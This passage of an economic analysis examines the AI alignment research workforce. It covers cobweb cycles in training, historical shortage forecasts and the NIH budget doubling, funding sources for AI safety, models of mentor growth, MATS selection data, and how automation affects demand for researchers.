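With *b* at 0.4, *bd* at 0.8 and *m* at 1, the multiplier is −0.57. A salary that is 10% too high is then followed by one 5.7% too low and one 3.3% too high, compared with 8% and 6.4% before. When salaries are low, the same people leave for other work, which reduces the glut. The benefit is smaller if newcomers take a year to arrive, since they can overshoot too, though employers will discover the overshoot sooner than they would with students.

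Employers can also change what engineers do. The National Academies note that employers may give some engineering tasks to technicians when engineers are scarce, and move engineers into sales or administration when they are plentiful. Employers who can't make such changes quickly may hire less able people instead. The quality of the work then declines, and a planner who watches only headcounts won't notice.

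In the biological sciences, more than 80% of new PhDs take temporary research posts called postdocs, according to the National Academies. When demand rises, employers can hire from this pool of trained people immediately, until it runs out. The pool exists because many scientists spend years waiting for a permanent job.

### Would alignment have a cobweb?

Alignment has a short training lag and a long one. Someone who gets a MATS extension finishes fourteen to twenty months after applying, so a cobweb cycle among fellows would take between about two and three and a half years. A cobweb cycle among doctoral students would take at least twelve years. If forecasts of human-level AI around 2030 are right, the doctoral cycle would be less than half complete by then.

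Lateral entry should reduce the swings, because many alignment researchers trained for something else. It works better for junior posts than for senior ones. An AI company can move a strong software engineer onto an alignment team within weeks, but it can't find someone to lead a research agenda that quickly unless research taste carries over from other fields as well as Anthropic hopes. Newcomers who take one fellowship after another while they look for a job are a reserve much like the postdocs, but they too are mostly junior.

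Pay probably influences entrants less in alignment research than in engineering. Many people apply because they are worried about AI, and some nonprofits pay far less than their staff could earn elsewhere. A weaker response to pay makes *d* smaller, which reduces the risk of a cobweb. It also means that low pay or a lack of jobs will discourage people less when the field has too many juniors.

Funded places may matter more than pay. Blume-Kohout and Clack found that each additional traineeship, fellowship or research assistantship paid for by the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of biomedical research, led to roughly one more new doctoral student in the same year. Alignment fellowships would probably follow the same pattern, since the selective ones turn away most of their applicants. If applications fell by half, most of these programs could still fill their places, though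 perhaps with weaker candidates. The number of people who train therefore depends mainly on funders. If funders add places when employers complain of vacancies and cut them when fellows can't find work, they could create a cobweb cycle by themselves.

Ryoo and Rosen conclude that governments shouldn't subsidise training ahead of demand unless they know more than students and employers do about the future market. Governments seldom do, but a large alignment funder might, because it decides how much of its own money will go to research posts. It could publish a two-year budget for those posts before applications open, so that applicants could judge their prospects from better information than this year's vacancies.

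To spot a cobweb cycle early, someone would have to record the number of applications and places for every cohort, the share of fellows in technical posts a year later, and junior pay compared with similar jobs elsewhere in AI. They would also need to record the total number of junior posts, because falling pay can have more than one cause.

| What happens to juniors' pay and job prospects | What happens to the number of junior posts filled | Likely explanation |
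|---|---|---|
| They get worse | It rises | More people have finished training |
| They get worse | It falls | Employers want fewer people, or have less money |
| They improve | It falls | Fewer people have finished training |
| They improve | It rises | Employers want more people, or have more money |

A cobweb would alternate between the first and third rows. After a large cohort made jobs harder to get, applications or places would fall. A year or two later, a smaller cohort would find jobs more easily, and applications would rise again. One bad year isn't enough evidence of a cobweb, because a single funder could cause it by changing its priorities. Two full swings would be much more convincing, especially if research budgets had stayed steady. Among fellows, they would take five to seven years to observe.

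Alignment has so far shown no sign of the downward half of the cycle. By Kidd's figures, applications to MATS were still growing fast in late 2025, when employers already had more juniors than they could absorb. Applicants may not have heard how hard it is to get a job, in which case applications could still fall. If they know and apply anyway, *d* is close to zero and alignment won't go through a cobweb cycle. The surplus of juniors would then continue until funders paid for more posts or cut the number of training places.

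## Shortage forecasts and funding surges in science

Research funders can start a boom and bust, just as students responding to salaries do in a cobweb cycle. If a few funders raise their budgets quickly, employers hire and training programmes expand, but the budgets may stop growing before the new trainees finish. Many of those trainees will then struggle to find work, even if no funder cuts its budget.

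In *Be Careful What You Wish For* (Issues in Science and Technology), Freeman and the economist John Van Reenen explain this with the *accelerator model*, which economists developed for business investment. A company that wants to produce more buys machines until it has enough, then buys only replacements. Its orders therefore drop sharply when its output merely stops growing. In research, spending corresponds to output, and newly hired researchers to new machines.

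Suppose funders pay for 1,000 research posts, and 5% of researchers leave each year. The number of posts then grows by 10% a year for five years, after which it stays constant. Training takes five years, and each year programmes admit as many students as there are openings.

| Year | Posts | Openings | Trainees who finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the surge | 1,000 | 50 | 50 |
| 1 | 1,100 | 150 | 50 |
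| 5 | 1,611 | 220 | 50 |
| 6 | 1,611 | 81 | 150 |
| 10 | 1,611 | 81 | 220 |

Openings fall by almost two-thirds in year 6, although the number of posts does not fall. From year 6 to year 10, about 915 trainees finish and compete for about 400 openings. During the surge, employers had about 915 openings and only 250 trainees to fill them, so they had to recruit from abroad or other fields. Most of those recruits still hold the posts the later trainees want.

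### The shortfall of 675,000

Forecasts of a shortage often come before a funding surge because they give funders a reason to spend. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the academic research in the United States, produced one of the best-known American examples. Its policy division first published the analysis in 1987 and repeated it in later papers, including *Future Scarcities of Scientists and Engineers* (1989). The division projected that by 2006 the country would have produced 675,000 too few graduates in science and engineering.

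Mervis (1991), in *Congress Presses Probe Into NSF Prediction Of Scientist Shortage*, describes the method. Peter House, who ran the division, knew that the number of college-age Americans would fall through most of the 1990s. House assumed that a steady 4% to 5% of them would take degrees in science or engineering, as in the past. The other assumption was that the country would require as many of these graduates each year as it had produced in 1984–86, which was a record. The calculation for each year was:

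shortfall = graduates per year in 1984–86 − (share taking these degrees × number of young people)

Twenty years of this added up to 675,000, or about 34,000 a year.

The formula doesn't include the number of jobs. If the number of graduates falls from a peak of 200,000 a year to 160,000, the formula gives a shortfall of 40,000, even if employers want only 150,000. Wells (1992), in *Review Process for the National Science Foundation's Science and Engineering Pipeline Study*, told Congress that NSF used "shortfall" for the gap between a historical or expected value and a later one, which is different from unmet need or demand.

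Most people who repeated NSF's shortfall figure took it for a shortage of workers. Marr's *Supplement to Projecting Science and Engineering Personnel Requirements for the 1990s* reproduces a table that traces one newspaper story back to its source. NSF's drafts projected a shortfall of 540,000 by 2000 and 675,000 by 2006. A federal task force wrote that the shortfall could reach 560,000 by 2010, and the Chronicle of Higher Education changed that date to 2000. A coalition of women's colleges raised the number to about 750,000, which a Maryland newspaper printed. Congress also got the date wrong when it cited 675,000 in a 1990 law to justify more spending on science education.

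In 1991 Howard Wolpe, who chaired a House oversight subcommittee, began investigating whether anyone had properly reviewed the study and whether NSF had a political motive for it. NSF named nine reviewers, and Wells and colleagues, who worked for Congress's auditors, contacted all of them. Eight said they had given no formal comments, and the ninth couldn't remember whether they had. NSF officials said that by "review" they had meant "professional interaction".

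The evidence on motive is mixed. House did the work while NSF's director was trying to double the agency's budget, and later wrote in a book that the shortfall had helped to justify the increase. But NSF's chief lobbyist told Mervis that the agency had never based a request for a particular sum on a looming shortage.

*Study Predicting Shortage of Engineers Called Flawed* (West, 1992) reports that expert witnesses at a hearing in April 1992 said the shortage had "never materialized" and that many fields had a surplus. House replied that the study described a hypothetical situation and was never meant as a forecast. In planners' terms, House was calling it a projection rather than a prediction. That fairly describes the arithmetic, but NSF had mailed the study to more than 2,000 people and did little to correct those who misread it.

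### The missing professors

Another famous forecast, *Prospects for Faculty in the Arts and Sciences* (1989) by former Princeton president William Bowen and Julie Ann Sosa, predicted a severe shortage of professors. *Projections of Shortages* (Ehrenberg, 1991) describes their method. They used professors' ages to estimate how many would retire, die or leave. They projected student numbers from population trends, and used the ratio of students to professors to estimate how many new professors colleges would want. They then compared this demand with the number of new PhDs likely to look for academic jobs. Gamson, Finnegan and Youn report that Bowen and Sosa expected about four candidates for every five posts between 1997 and 2002, and as few as seven for every ten in the humanities and social sciences.

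Bowen and Sosa's method was much better than House's because it estimated how many people colleges would hire. They also calculated demand in four ways, and the highest result was only 8% above the lowest, a range far too narrow to include what happened.

The University of California's *Workforce Projections and Job Market Trends for Graduate and Professional Degree Recipients* (1999) compares Bowen and Sosa's forecast with what happened in the 1990s. They had expected fewer new PhDs to seek academic careers, but the number of doctorates awarded each year rose by 30% between 1986 and 1996. Meanwhile, a recession led many states to cut their universities' budgets, and colleges hired almost 8% fewer new full-time professors in 1995 than in 1991. Even so, few PhDs were unemployed. In 1993 the unemployment rate was 1.7% among recent PhD graduates in science, engineering and the social sciences,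 compared with 6.8% for the whole workforce. But many of these graduates were in temporary posts or working outside their field.

The University of California thinks that doctorates rose partly because students and universities had heard about the forecast shortage. Given the dates, this effect could only have been small. A student who read about the shortage in 1989 and started a doctorate would have finished in about 1995. By 1993, new doctorates in science and engineering were already 26% above NSF's projection for that year. Most of those graduates must have started before the forecasts became famous. The forecasts could have contributed to the further 8% rise between 1993 and 1996.

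### What the National Research Council recommended

A committee of experts reviewed models of this kind for NSF. Its report, the National Research Council's *Forecasting Demand and Supply of Doctoral Scientists and Engineers* (2000), lists what NSF's forecasters had missed: the recession, the end of the Cold War and the resulting loss of defence jobs, and a law that let professors work past the usual retirement age. The law's importance is debatable, since Bowen and Sosa had tested its likely effect and found it small.

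The committee also criticised the models' design. Most were *gap models*, which project supply and demand separately and subtract one from the other. They leave out everything that normally closes a gap, such as higher pay, immigration, and people who move in from other fields.

These adjustments would not have made the 1989 forecasts accurate, because they don't help forecasters predict a recession. George Johnson, an economist who wrote a paper for the committee, counted at least ten outside influences on pay and employment in such professions, and forecasters can predict only two or three of them far ahead. The committee thought that regular updates would have reduced the errors and given earlier warning, which seems right. It also wanted forecasters to admit how large their errors could be.

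By 1995 forecasts had shifted from shortage to surplus. That year William Massy and Charles Goldman estimated that about 22% of new science and engineering doctorates might not find suitable work if the conditions of the early 1990s continued. Within four years the University of California reported a better job market in most fields and expected to need more doctoral students. Forecasters had projected shortages when the job market was good and surpluses when it was bad, so their forecasts mostly reflected conditions at the time.

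The National Research Council concluded that NSF should collect data but stop producing or sponsoring official forecasts, because an agency whose budget might grow after a shortage forecast has a conflict of interest.

### Alarm, boom and bust

The demographer Michael Teitelbaum argues that episodes like these form a pattern. His book *Falling Behind?*, reviewed in *Are U.S. scientists and engineers in short supply?* (Ivanchev, 2019), describes five American cycles since the Second World War, each lasting ten to twenty years. Each began with an alarm about a shortage. The government then paid for more research and training, or let in more skilled workers. When the money or enthusiasm ran out, the new scientists faced a poor job market. Younger students saw this and chose other careers, which made the next alarm more plausible.

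During the Cold War, warnings of a shortage of scientists usually came from government officials worried about the Soviet Union. Later they came from technology companies that wanted workers, universities that wanted research money, and campaigners for immigration.

Teitelbaum's evidence is historical, and Ivanchev notes that the book contains little quantitative analysis. Five cases also can't show how often an alarm leads to a bust, because that would require counting the alarms that Congress ignored and the booms that ended well. An article in the Washington Monthly rejected the argument altogether, calling Teitelbaum a shortage "naysayer" and insisting that the United States does produce too few scientists and engineers. The two sides may partly be talking about different fields. In the Press Herald, Teitelbaum accepted that some specialties, including petroleum engineering, were short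 of people, but wrote that only about one in five young biomedical PhDs was likely to get the kind of permanent academic post most of them wanted.

### Doubling the NIH budget

By then, biomedicine had been through the best-documented funding surge. In 1998 members of Congress from both parties wanted to double the budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) over ten years. The Clinton administration chose to do it in five (Freeman and Van Reenen, 2009, *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?*). The budget rose from about $14 billion in 1998 to $27 billion in 2003, an increase of 66% after adjusting for the rising cost of biomedical research. Congress and the Bush administration then nearly froze the budget, and by 2007 inflation had reduced its real value to 10.9% below its 2004 peak.

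Freeman and Van Reenen write in Issues in Science and Technology that this drop in the NIH budget largely undid the increase, but their figures don't support that. The budget rose 66% in real terms from its 1998 level and then fell 10.9%, which left it 48% higher than in 1998. Biomedical researchers had a funding crisis despite this net increase.

The speed of the increase probably made it less productive. Freeman and Van Reenen assume that the cost of expanding rises faster than the rate of expansion, because laboratories have to bid for the same few people and buildings. Suppose the cost is proportional to the square of each year's growth. Growing by 20 units a year for five years costs 5 × 20² = 2,000, while reaching the same size by growing 10 units a year for ten years costs 10 × 10² = 1,000. American laboratories did not publish noticeably faster after 1999 than before, but this is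 weak evidence because nobody knows what slower growth would have produced.

Trainee numbers did not adjust when the budget stopped growing, because students and postdocs do most of the work in a biomedical laboratory. Paula Stephan, an economist quoted in Pacific Standard's *How We’re Unintentionally Defunding the National Institutes of Health*, argues that universities therefore have a reason to keep recruiting them whatever their job prospects. A laboratory head who takes a new doctoral student every two years for thirty years will train fifteen, but a field of constant size needs only one of them to replace the laboratory head. Even if 44% drop out, the highest rate given in *A fair deal for PhD students and postdocs*, eight will finish. The number of American biomedical graduate students doubled between 1979 and 2009, and NIH research grants paid for most of the increase. When the number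 of grants levels off, laboratories still want as many new students each year as they did at the peak.

Grant applications, by contrast, rose because researchers responded to lower odds by submitting more proposals. While the NIH budget was doubling, about 25% of applications for new grants succeeded. Between 2003 and 2006, NIH made 20% fewer new awards, yet researchers submitted more proposals. Suppose 400 researchers send one proposal each and NIH funds 100 of them. NIH then cuts the number of awards to 80, and half the researchers respond by sending a second proposal. There are now 600 proposals, and only 13% succeed. Someone who sends one has about half the chance they had before, while someone who sends two still has a 25% chance of at least one award, so everyone has a reason to send two. Once they all do, 10% of proposals succeed, NIH still makes 80 awards, and researchers spend twice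 as long on applications as they did at the start.

The real figures followed this pattern. By 2007, researchers who won an award had submitted about two proposals for it. The success rate across all research project grants, a broader category, fell from 31% in 1998 to 18% in 2011.

Young researchers did worst. The average age at which scientists first won NIH's main grant for independent researchers rose from 37.3 in the mid-1980s to 42.9 in 2005. The share of these grants going to people aged 35 or under fell from 22% in 1980 to 3% in 2005. This trend began long before NIH's budget started to double in 1998, so the doubling didn't cause it, but it didn't reverse it. The doubling also drew in many more postdocs, especially from abroad, who had to compete for independent posts after the budget stopped growing.

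### Where alignment's money comes from

Alignment organisations lost a large funder in November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt after its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had committed fraud. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* describes the damage to nonprofits that had counted on grants promised by the Future Fund, a programme of FTX's charitable arm. Some also had to return money they had already received. The field kept growing, partly because other funders remained.

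The sums below come from a list of funders compiled in mid-2026 and cover all kinds of AI safety work, including policy. Many are estimates from public information, and some money may be counted twice because funders give to each other.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
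| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |
| Six smaller funders | $29 million | At least $50 million |
| Total | About $550 million | About $1.8 billion |

If these estimates are right, funding will have more than tripled in a year, whereas the NIH surge took five years to raise real spending by two-thirds.

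Coefficient Giving may give less to AI in 2026 than the $1 billion or so that its AI teams expected in May. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), published in March, reported that its grants for technical AI safety had grown from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, but warned that its AI giving might not rise dramatically in 2026. In September, Smith (2026) spoke to its chief executive, Alexander Berger, and reported in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* that Coefficient was on track to give $2 billion in total. About half of that is a one-off increase for global health, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. The other half has to cover farm animals, biosecurity and housing policy as well as AI, so Coefficient can spend $1 billion on AI only if its total for the year ends well above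 $2 billion.

Much larger sums may follow. The OpenAI Foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI and plans to give at least $1 billion in 2026 across all its causes. Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, which Transformer estimated at about $38 billion in March, when investors valued the company at $380 billion. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated in May that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and staff would together have about $370 billion for philanthropy. If they gave away 10% a year, that would be $37 billion.

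Most of this money isn't available yet. Ransohoff's estimate assumes that both companies list on the stock market, and Anthropic was still amending its filing for a listing in November 2026. The founders' pledges aren't legally binding. Much of the money will go to other causes, such as malaria prevention and political campaigns. But even 5% of $37 billion a year would be $1.85 billion, enough to double what all the funders in the table expect to give in 2026.

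### If AI valuations fell

TNW argues that independent scrutiny of AI increasingly depends on the share prices of the companies being scrutinized. A crash in those prices would then cut funding for this work just as the case for it grew stronger.

Only the OpenAI Foundation's $250 million, 14% of the total for 2026, clearly comes from shares in an AI developer. If the foundation halved its giving, the total would fall by just 7%. Coefficient's money comes mainly from the Facebook fortune of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. A crash in the value of OpenAI or Anthropic wouldn't wipe out that fortune, though it isn't completely safe, because Facebook's parent company also invests heavily in AI.

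The argument is much stronger for the next few years. Suppose Anthropic's founders and staff add $2 billion a year for AI safety, bringing the total to about $3.8 billion. If AI valuations then halve, and giving from the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's donors halves with them, the total falls by 30%. If the number of research jobs fell by the same share and 10% of researchers left each year, employers who wanted to avoid layoffs would have to stop hiring for more than three years. Everyone in training at the time would be looking for a first job during the freeze. AI companies would probably cut safety hiring too, so applicants couldn't count on finding jobs in industry.

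Several things could limit the loss of funding after a crash. Donors who sell shares beforehand keep the money, and Anthropic let current and former employees sell up to $6 billion worth in February 2026. Unlike the FTX money, these donations come from legitimate earnings, so bankruptcy lawyers are unlikely to demand them back. A foundation can also maintain its grants by spending a larger share of its remaining assets. One that holds $100 million and gives away $10 million a year could lose half its assets and still give the same amount for five years, long enough for most current trainees to finish. But the OpenAI Foundation's endowment is largely a stake in one company, and its directors may not want to sell shares after the price has collapsed.

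Multi-year grants help people who already have jobs. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep untrustworthy AI systems under control, received $36.6 million from Coefficient in November 2025. A grant of that size could protect a small organisation's staff through a bad year or two, but the organisation wouldn't have to hire any of the fellows who finished in that time.

Government budgets don't depend on AI share prices. But Berger told Smith that government AI institutes have found it hard to keep staff. A government can also stop increasing a research budget as abruptly as any donor, as the history of NIH shows.

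Whether a crash would come at the worst time for alignment depends on its cause. If investors lost confidence because AI had stopped improving, alignment researchers would have less money but more time to do their work. But valuations could also fall because competition had driven down prices or computing cost too much, and AI might then keep improving while the money for alignment shrank. Either way, trainees would be looking for work in a shrinking field.

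### Too few people to give the money away

For now, many funders have more money than their staff can distribute. By one estimate, only 30 to 60 people are grantmakers in AI safety. That is plausible, since the funders in the table have about 110 staff working on AI safety, and presumably not all of them choose grants. Each grantmaker would have to place an average of $30 million to $60 million for the group to give away $1.8 billion in a year.

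In March, Coefficient Giving described its grantmakers' time as scarce. In May it extended a hiring deadline because too few people had applied, and said that hiring one fewer grantmaker usually leaves millions of dollars unspent for another year. One critic doubted this, noting that the Survival and Flourishing Fund hires people for a month or two and gives away millions on their advice. A Coefficient manager replied that good organisations can still be short of money because they want other funders or are waiting for a review. The manager added that Coefficient increasingly looks for founders to start new organisations, which takes far more time than judging applications.

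A shortage of grantmakers slows the surge in funding, and by Freeman and Van Reenen's reasoning slower growth should waste less money, but the unspent money accumulates. If funders then hired many more grantmakers at once, they could release several years' worth of grants together, and the number of new posts would jump and then drop, as it did in biomedicine.

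## How many newcomers experienced researchers can train

Even if funders hired enough grantmakers, experienced researchers would still have to train the people the grants paid for. These researchers do much of the field's best work, and teaching takes time away from it. *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* (Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues) reports that 95% of the mentors in one cohort would have made slower progress on their own projects if they had taken another fellow.

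The median fellow in that cohort got two hours a week of a mentor's time, and the mean was three. A mentor with three fellows might therefore spend six to nine hours a week on them, or less if they meet as a group. In return, three people work full-time on projects that the mentor has usually helped shape, so the mentor's research agenda may advance faster even if the mentor runs fewer experiments. Some of the fellows will also become mentors themselves later.

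### How the number of mentors grows

The stock-and-flow sum works for mentors too, except that the number of entrants depends on how many mentors there were some years ago:

mentors next year = mentors this year × (1 − attrition) + new mentors

new mentors = mentors *L* years earlier × trainees per mentor × share who become mentors

Here *L* is the number of years a new trainee takes to become a mentor. If *L* is four, the people who become mentors in 2030 began training under mentors in 2026.

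Suppose each mentor takes one trainee a year and 5% of mentors leave each year. If 10% of trainees become mentors, the number of mentors eventually grows by about 4% a year. If 30% do, it grows by about 15%. If only 5% do, it doesn't grow, because the new mentors only replace those who leave. Growth also takes time to start. A field that began with 100 mentors and no trainees would have 86 mentors after three years, before the first ten trainees qualified.

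The table changes one number at a time.

| Change | Growth if a tenth become mentors | Growth if three tenths do |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 15% |
| Attrition falls from 5% to 2.5% | 6% | 16% |
| Lag falls from four years to two | 5% | 20% |
| Each mentor takes two trainees a year | 10% | 25% |

Doubling either the number of trainees per mentor or the share of trainees who become mentors has the largest effect. The two changes have equal effects because the model multiplies these numbers, but doubling the share wouldn't take more of the mentors' time, so a funder should care a great deal about it. That share is much smaller than the share of fellows who stay in the field, because many people work in research for years without supervising anyone.

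### When mentors train too many people

Universities, by contrast, train more researchers than they can employ as professors. *Too Many PhD Graduates or Too Few Academic Job Openings* (Larson, Ghaffarzadegan and Xue, 2013) adapts the basic reproduction number, R₀, from epidemiology, where it is the number of people one infected person infects when nobody is immune. For universities, R₀ is the number of doctoral graduates one professor produces over a career. In American engineering it was 7.8, so if the number of professorships stays constant, only one graduate in 7.8, or 12.8%, can become a professor.

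Roy, Velasco and Edwards (2024), in *Competition for engineering tenure-track faculty positions in the United States*, updated the figure with a simple formula that assumes a career of 20 years:

R₀ = doctoral graduates per year ÷ professors × 20

The average for 2006 to 2021 was 8.1, which gives a graduate about a one in eight chance. The chance fell from 18.5% in 2006 to 10.9% in 2014 and has barely changed since. Computer science is close to the engineering average.

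The magazine *Discover* objected that Larson and colleagues' formula assumes every graduate wants to be a professor. Larson and colleagues acknowledge that some don't pursue professorships, but don't estimate how many. Roy and colleagues cite a survey in which fewer than half of graduate students wanted a long-term academic career. If only half of engineering graduates compete for professorships, each one's chance rises from one in eight to about one in four. The formula also assumes that universities add no posts. If all graduates competed but the number of professorships grew by 3% a year, the chance would instead rise to about one in five.

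In the mentor model, 5% attrition means that the average mentor stays for 20 years. At one trainee a year, R₀ is 20, more than twice the figure for engineering. In a field of constant size, only one trainee in 20 could then become a mentor, compared with six in 20 in the field that grows by 15% a year. Suppose the growing field reaches 100 mentors and funders stop adding senior posts. Five posts will fall vacant each year, but about 20 trainees will qualify for them in the first year and 30 in the fourth. A shortage of mentors can therefore become a surplus of candidates within a few years, even if training doesn't change.

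A high R₀ is less worrying in alignment than in a university department, because many alignment jobs don't involve supervising anyone. The other 19 trainees could still have useful careers running experiments, as long as someone pays for those jobs.

### Are good mentors scarce?

MATS has become much harder to get into, for both mentors and fellows. In the discussion of *AI safety undervalues founders*, Kidd said that MATS accepted 33% of fellow applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025. Its acceptance rate for mentors fell from 100% in summer 2022 to 27% for winter 2026.

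The 4.3% includes people who never finished applying. Among those who finished, the rate was about 7%. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* reports 126 offers to 2,203 applicants in summer 2026, or 5.7%. That figure is best compared with the 7%, so getting in has become harder still. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* shows that completed applications rose by half between those two summers.

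The number of fellows per mentor has fallen, which seems to contradict the idea that too few people are willing to mentor. In winter 2023–24, 20 mentors supervised 63 fellows. A cohort now has about 100 mentors and 120 fellows, so the number of mentors has grown fivefold while the number of fellows has only doubled, although some of the 100 supervise jointly, which exaggerates the change.

MATS reports that 87 people applied to be mentors for winter 2024–25. Together they wanted 223 fellows, and MATS planned for 80. Twelve advisers rated the applicants out of 10. MATS accepted those who averaged 7 or more, plus some between 5 and 7 to broaden the range of research, for a total of 38 mentors. Some of them then took fewer fellows than MATS had offered. MATS tried to add mentors to make up the difference, but placed only 77 fellows.

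MATS had rejected about 50 willing mentors and still couldn't fill its last three places, which suggests that quality was a limit. But late changes are hard to arrange, and MATS had set its cut-offs partly to fit the number of places. Money was also a limit in winter 2023–24, when MATS couldn't afford to give its mentors all the fellows they wanted.

Willing mentors are therefore not scarce, at least for a short programme that pays the fellows and finds them somewhere to work, though mentors whom experts rate highly are scarcer. The supervision that employers told MATS they lacked is also a much larger commitment, because it means managing a junior employee for years rather than supervising a fellow for twelve weeks.

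Nobody knows how much worse the rejected mentors would have been. MATS could get some idea by comparing the later careers of fellows whose mentors scored between 5 and 7 with the careers of fellows whose mentors scored higher. If the two groups differed little, MATS could accept many of the mentors it now turns away.

### Getting more from each mentor

A research manager meets fellows every week, asks what is holding them up and reports back to their mentor. Fellows can also tell a manager about problems they would hide from a mentor who decides whether they get an extension. Ethan Perez, a mentor who tried the arrangement in 2023, said the manager's notes gave him almost all the value of his own check-ins.

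The survey results, from only about 15 mentors, are less impressive. The median mentor in winter 2023–24 gained four productive hours over ten weeks, and the average was about nine. One fellow takes 20 to 30 hours of a mentor's time over the same period, so the median gain is at most a fifth of the time another fellow would require.

Research managers seem to make fellows more productive. Daniel Filan, a senior research manager at MATS, reports that fellows believe research management helps them get 18% more done. A manager with six fellows would then add about as much work as one extra fellow (6 × 18% = 108%). The estimates come from a recruitment post, and Filan isn't sure they are accurate. Even if they are, a manager's salary is a high price for one fellow's work unless mentors have no time for another fellow.

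Mentors could also take larger groups. Xing, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Academic mentees succeed in big groups, but thrive in small groups*, used records of more than 300,000 chemists, physicists and neuroscientists. They counted trainees as having survived in academia if they trained at least one person in the next 25 years, so the survival rate measures almost exactly the same thing as the share in the mentor model. Among people who graduated in the 1990s, survival was 30% to 40% lower for trainees from the largest quarter of groups than for those from the smallest quarter. The survivors from large groups had more trainees and more citations than the survivors from small groups.

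If doubling the number of trainees per mentor reduced the share who become mentors by 35%, growth in the first column of the table would rise from 4% to 6%, instead of the 10% it would reach if the share stayed the same. If the share fell by more than half, growth would drop below 4%. The comparison may not show what would happen in alignment, since large groups may attract students who always meant to go into industry.

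An AI tutor might save mentors more time than a research manager does, but there is much less evidence for this. MATS already uses language models to score applications, so mentors in summer 2026 had to consider only 804 of the 2,203 applicants. Teaching is harder to delegate to AI. A tutor can explain a method or find a bug, but fellows could usually get that help elsewhere, and whether a tutor can teach research taste is less clear. It also can't give a reference that employers trust. In a survey of MATS alumni, 21 people said their mentor's reference had helped their career, compared with 32 who credited better research skills.

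MATS could fairly easily run a trial by giving a random half of its fellows an AI tutor, then comparing the two halves on how many hours their mentors spent and how good the research was. Kidd has discussed choosing among MATS applicants at random to measure the programme's effect. The tutor trial would have a smaller downside, because nobody would lose a place.

### Finding mentors elsewhere

Recruiting senior people from other fields avoids most of the training lag. If the number recruited each year equaled 5% of the field's mentors, growth in the 4% example would rise to about 8% once the recruits could supervise.

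Researchers who switch fields may not be as good in their new field as in their old one. Hill, Yin and colleagues analysed millions of papers and patents and found that the further researchers move from their previous work, the less impact their new work has. They call this the "pivot penalty". It holds in nearly every area of science, though some people may change direction because their old work was going badly.

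People who switch disciplines early in their careers are also at a disadvantage. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) finds that applicants to doctoral programmes are less likely to get in if they come from another discipline. Having a referee who publishes in the new discipline seems to remove about three quarters of this disadvantage. Applicants who switch and enrol are less likely to graduate, and no more likely to produce exceptional work.

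At MATS too, references from people at AI safety organisations are more strongly associated with selection than any other kind of reference, but they add little to predictions of how mentors will later rate fellows (MATS, 2026). MATS may therefore be turning away good outsiders because they lack such references. An experienced physicist who wants to move into alignment would probably benefit from working for a few months with someone in the field who can then vouch for them.

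Kidd's preferred remedy is more founders, who can create organisations that hire and train people. Kidd acknowledges having a conflict of interest as a founder and less evidence than would be ideal. One critic replied that anyone who only wants the field to grow can join a large organisation such as Anthropic, which can absorb many more people. The critic also worried that inexperienced founders would end up selling training environments to AI companies. Kidd knew of only two start-ups from the AI safety community that had done this, compared with about 150 organisations that promote safety.

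A new organisation adds jobs straight away but doesn't add mentors. If it hires three senior researchers from other alignment groups, those groups have three fewer people to supervise their juniors. Founders help more when they bring in senior people from outside the field or give experienced researchers their first chance to lead. About 10% of MATS alumni have co-founded AI safety start-ups that are still active. MATS's *Autumn 2026* programme included its first track for founders and field-builders, but the programme ended on 4 December, so it is too early to judge the track's results.

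### Does fast growth lower quality?

An influential 2022 memo argued against turning AI safety into a mass movement, because rapid growth would dilute the field's quality. Kidd replies that programmes can keep their standards high however many people apply, and that most talented people don't yet work on AI safety. Kidd also expects a larger field to achieve more, even if the average researcher became weaker.

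The critic doubted that programmes can keep their standards, because people who feel unfairly excluded have a reason to game the selection process or push for lower standards, as has happened at elite universities. The critic thought the typical MATS fellow had become worse over several cohorts, and claimed that half of the fellows could hardly explain why AI might threaten humanity's survival. Kidd disagreed, and said that mentors' ratings, job placements and coding test scores had consistently risen.

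MATS has since published the ratings in *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* Mentors' ratings of fellows averaged 7.20, 7.34, 7.16 and 7.52 out of 10 in four successive cohorts from summer 2024 to winter 2026. MATS reasonably calls this stable. The averages don't support the critic's claim of a steady decline or Kidd's claim of a steady rise.

The coding scores are weak evidence too. In three cohorts, they predicted who got in but not how mentors later rated the fellows. This may be partly because nearly everyone admitted had done well on the test. Applications as a whole explained only 8% to 34% of the variation in mentors' ratings, depending on the cohort. MATS can therefore reject far more people than it used to without getting much better fellows.

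The ratings don't settle the dispute, because the critic compared recent fellows with the earliest cohorts, which the data don't cover. The number of fellows rated also barely changed, from 95 in the first of the four cohorts to 93 in the last, so the ratings can't show the effect of fast growth. And mentors who liked a fellow tended to give high marks for everything, from research skill to knowledge of AI safety, so fellows could have become better engineers and worse strategists without the average changing.

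The fellows' written work would be a better test. In winter 2023–24, MATS required every fellow to write a research plan explaining which AI risk the project addressed and how it would help. If MATS has similar plans from other cohorts, it could ask outside researchers to grade them all by the same standard, without telling the graders which year each plan came from.

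## How automation changes the demand for people

A funder who pays for training today has to guess how much alignment research AI will do by the time the trainee finishes. AI can take over some of a researcher's tasks, such as writing the code for an experiment, and speed up others that the researcher still directs. It also creates new work, because somebody has to check what it produces.

Most jobs will change in all of these ways, since AI is much better at some tasks than others. The research group Epoch AI made a first attempt at a full list of the tasks in AI research, with more than sixty tasks rated from 0 to 5 by how far current AI automates each one. Planners couldn't use even a perfect list to work out how many people employers will want, because that also depends on how much more research employers would do if it became cheaper.

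### Faster experiments can mean fewer people or more

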